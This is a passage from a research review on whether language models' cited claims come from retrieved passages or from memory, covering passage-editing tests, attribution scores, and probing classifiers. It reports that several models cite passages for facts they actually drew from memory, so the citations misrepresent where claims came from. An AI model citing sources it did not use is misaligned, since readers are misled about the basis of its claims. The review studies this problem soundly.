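| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% |
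| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% |

The four larger models cited passages about as often for claims they made from memory as for claims they took from the passages. In one example, every passage dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866. Qwen2.5-7B correctly wrote that the empire began in 1037, but cited two of those passages. A reader who saw only the citations would think the date came from the passages.

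In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model gave the edited value but also stated the value it remembered and objected that the source looked wrong. The researchers had not planned for such answers and counted them as following the passages. Excluding them would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Three people also labelled 120 of this model's answers. When most of them chose the same label, it matched the automatic one 82.8% of the time. Most of the mismatches were answers that followed the passage while objecting to it.

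The size of the edit also affected the result. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years, 8.2% when it moved by 18 to 40 years, as in the table, and 16.3% when it moved by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the researchers say the test is better described as measuring "resistance to contradicting evidence". They regard the smallest edits as the fairest test of where a claim came from. The rate was also higher with four worked examples in the prompt (12.6%) than with none (5.4%).

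An earlier version of the test had a more serious flaw, because the researchers edited the text of each passage but not its title. A passage edited to give the year as 2029 could still have the title "2016 Summer Olympics", and a model that read 2016 there would seem to have remembered it. People who checked the labels noticed this. In 31% to 95% of the cases labelled as memory, depending on the model and dataset, the true value was still visible in a title or the question.

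Editing the titles and excluding questions that contained the value lowered the rate from 12.4% to 6.5% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. The uncorrected figures had looked trustworthy because they were similar across datasets. Any test that edits a source can fail this way if the tester misses a copy of the fact.

This test shows which source the model followed when its memory and the passages disagreed. In the original prompt they agreed, so the answer could have come from either. The model might have copied 1890 from the encyclopaedia and turned to memory only when the edited passages gave an unlikely date. The researchers acknowledge that a model can use a passage and still resist an edit to it. Since the edit changes every passage, the test also can't show which one supplied the date.

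### Telling memory from context without an edit

Editing the source requires generating a new answer for every claim. The researchers therefore compared ten methods on the same claims to see whether a score that takes less compute could predict the result of the edit. The table gives each method's AUROC, averaged over the six models.

| What the method measures | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Change in the model's predictions at the disputed token when the passages are added (two methods) | 0.79 |
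| The same kind of comparison over the whole sentence (two methods) | 0.67 and 0.70 |
| Sufficiency | 0.67 |
| Leave-one-out (two versions) | about 0.61 |
| Necessity | 0.59 |
| Whether the passages support the claim | 0.51 |
| TrustMargin, which compares likelihoods | 0.46 |

One of the two best methods uses entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token:

entropy = − sum over tokens of p(token) × log p(token)

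Suppose that, without the passages, the model assigns equal probability to 100 possible years for the bridge's opening. Its entropy is log 100, or 4.6 nats. If it instead assigns 1890 a probability of 0.90 and divides the rest equally among ten other years, its entropy is about 0.56 nats. In either case, passages that state the year reduce the entropy to almost zero. The reduction is much smaller in the second case because the model could already predict the year, so a small reduction suggests that the answer came from memory.

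But a model that can recall a date may still take it from a passage. Qwen2.5-7B could give the right value without any passages for 220 of its claims. When the passages were edited, it kept the original value for 29 of these claims and gave the edited value for the other 191. Of the 205 claims whose value it couldn't give without passages, about six were classified as coming from memory. Claims were therefore over four times as likely to be classified as coming from memory when the model could recall the fact.

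A rule that attributes every fact the model knew to memory would catch 29 of the 35 memory claims, but it would also wrongly flag 191 of the 390 others. Its AUROC is about 0.67, so much of the best method's 0.78 for this model could come from detecting only whether the model knew the fact. Among facts the model knew, the best method's AUROC fell to 0.65. The researchers conclude that the method measures what the model knew rather than what it used. Measurements taken with the passages in the prompt did not help, because the model was then confident of the date wherever it came from.

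The method isn't ready to serve as a warning system either. If a false alarm is as bad as a missed case, flagging claims helps only when more than half of the flags are right, and at best 45% were. A real system also wouldn't know which token to examine. When the method checked every number in an answer by Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

Support checking did no better than chance at separating claims from memory from claims from context, even when the checker read only the cited passage. The paper's explanation, that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer, is plausible for ordinary sources but doesn't fit this experiment, which removed the remembered value from every passage. As a result, none of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 claims from memory matched the passages, while 96.5% of its cited claims from context matched a cited passage. Searching the cited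 passage for the date would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The experiment therefore shows that these checkers overlook wrong dates, but it doesn't test whether checking support can identify a claim's origin when memory and the source agree.

### Knowledge placed in the weights or in the prompt

Researchers can also control what a model knows. Trinh and colleagues trained two models on a collection of cybersecurity texts. The models learned the material: when they answered without any passages, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 42.2% to 76.6% and Qwen3-8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%. The researchers then gave the models each of 1,987 test questions with three passages from the training texts and three from texts held back from that training. The four attribution methods they used could barely separate the two groups of passages.

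Trinh and colleagues also compared each method's ranking of the passages before and after training. Their similarity measure, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking and equals 1 for identical rankings, ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. They argue that a faithful method should give the same ranking both times, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned the same fact.

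That requirement is reasonable, and the low agreement is a failure, if "decided" means that the information in the passage supports the answer. If it means that the answer would have been different without the passage, the scores should change, because training has made the passage less necessary, and the low agreement could be correct.

The near-chance results are also hard to interpret. Each label records whether a passage came from the training texts, not whether the model used it. For two of the methods, Trinh and colleagues attributed a passage to the prompt if it received more than an equal share of the credit, and to memory otherwise. A useless passage from the unseen texts would correctly get a low score, but the rule would then attribute it to memory, which would count as an error. The results do show that a low attribution score doesn't indicate that a passage repeats something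 the model knows.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, make only one source of the answer available at a time, either a passage or the model's memory. Suppose a Wikipedia passage about the Forth Bridge names one of its engineers, Benjamin Baker. They first ask the model for his name in three ways, without showing it the passage. If the model gives his name at least once, they delete the name from the passage, so a correct answer must come from memory. If it never does, they leave the name in, so a correct answer must come from the passage.

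They then train a probe, a small classifier that predicts which source the model used, based on the model's internal activations as it answers. On new examples for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the best probes reached F1 scores of 0.95 to 0.96. Classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording revealed the source in some cases but not most.

A probe could reach such scores by detecting only whether the answer appears in the passage, not whether the model used it. Brink and colleagues tested this with questions that the model could answer from memory, adding an unrelated passage that happened to contain the answer. A simple linear probe fell to 0.724 and a more complex one to 0.541, close to chance. When the unrelated passage was random, the probe still attributed 92% of answers to memory, so it wasn't just detecting that a passage was present.

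Brink and colleagues object that tests like the one in *Cited but Unused* do not separate where an answer came from and how a model resolves a conflict. Their own probe still worked fairly well on prompts that contradicted the model's memory, with F1 scores of 0.77 to 0.81, although it had never been trained on such conflicts. This is better evidence that the probe detects which source the model followed, since both the prompt and the model's memory were available.

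Ordinary prompts often contain a fact that the model also remembers. When either the passage or the model's memory would have been enough to produce the answer, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage. Brink and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models usually rely on the passage over memory. The result does show that the probe isn't just detecting stored knowledge, but a probe that partly detects whether the answer appears in the passage would give the same result. Their training examples can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because each one had only one possible source.
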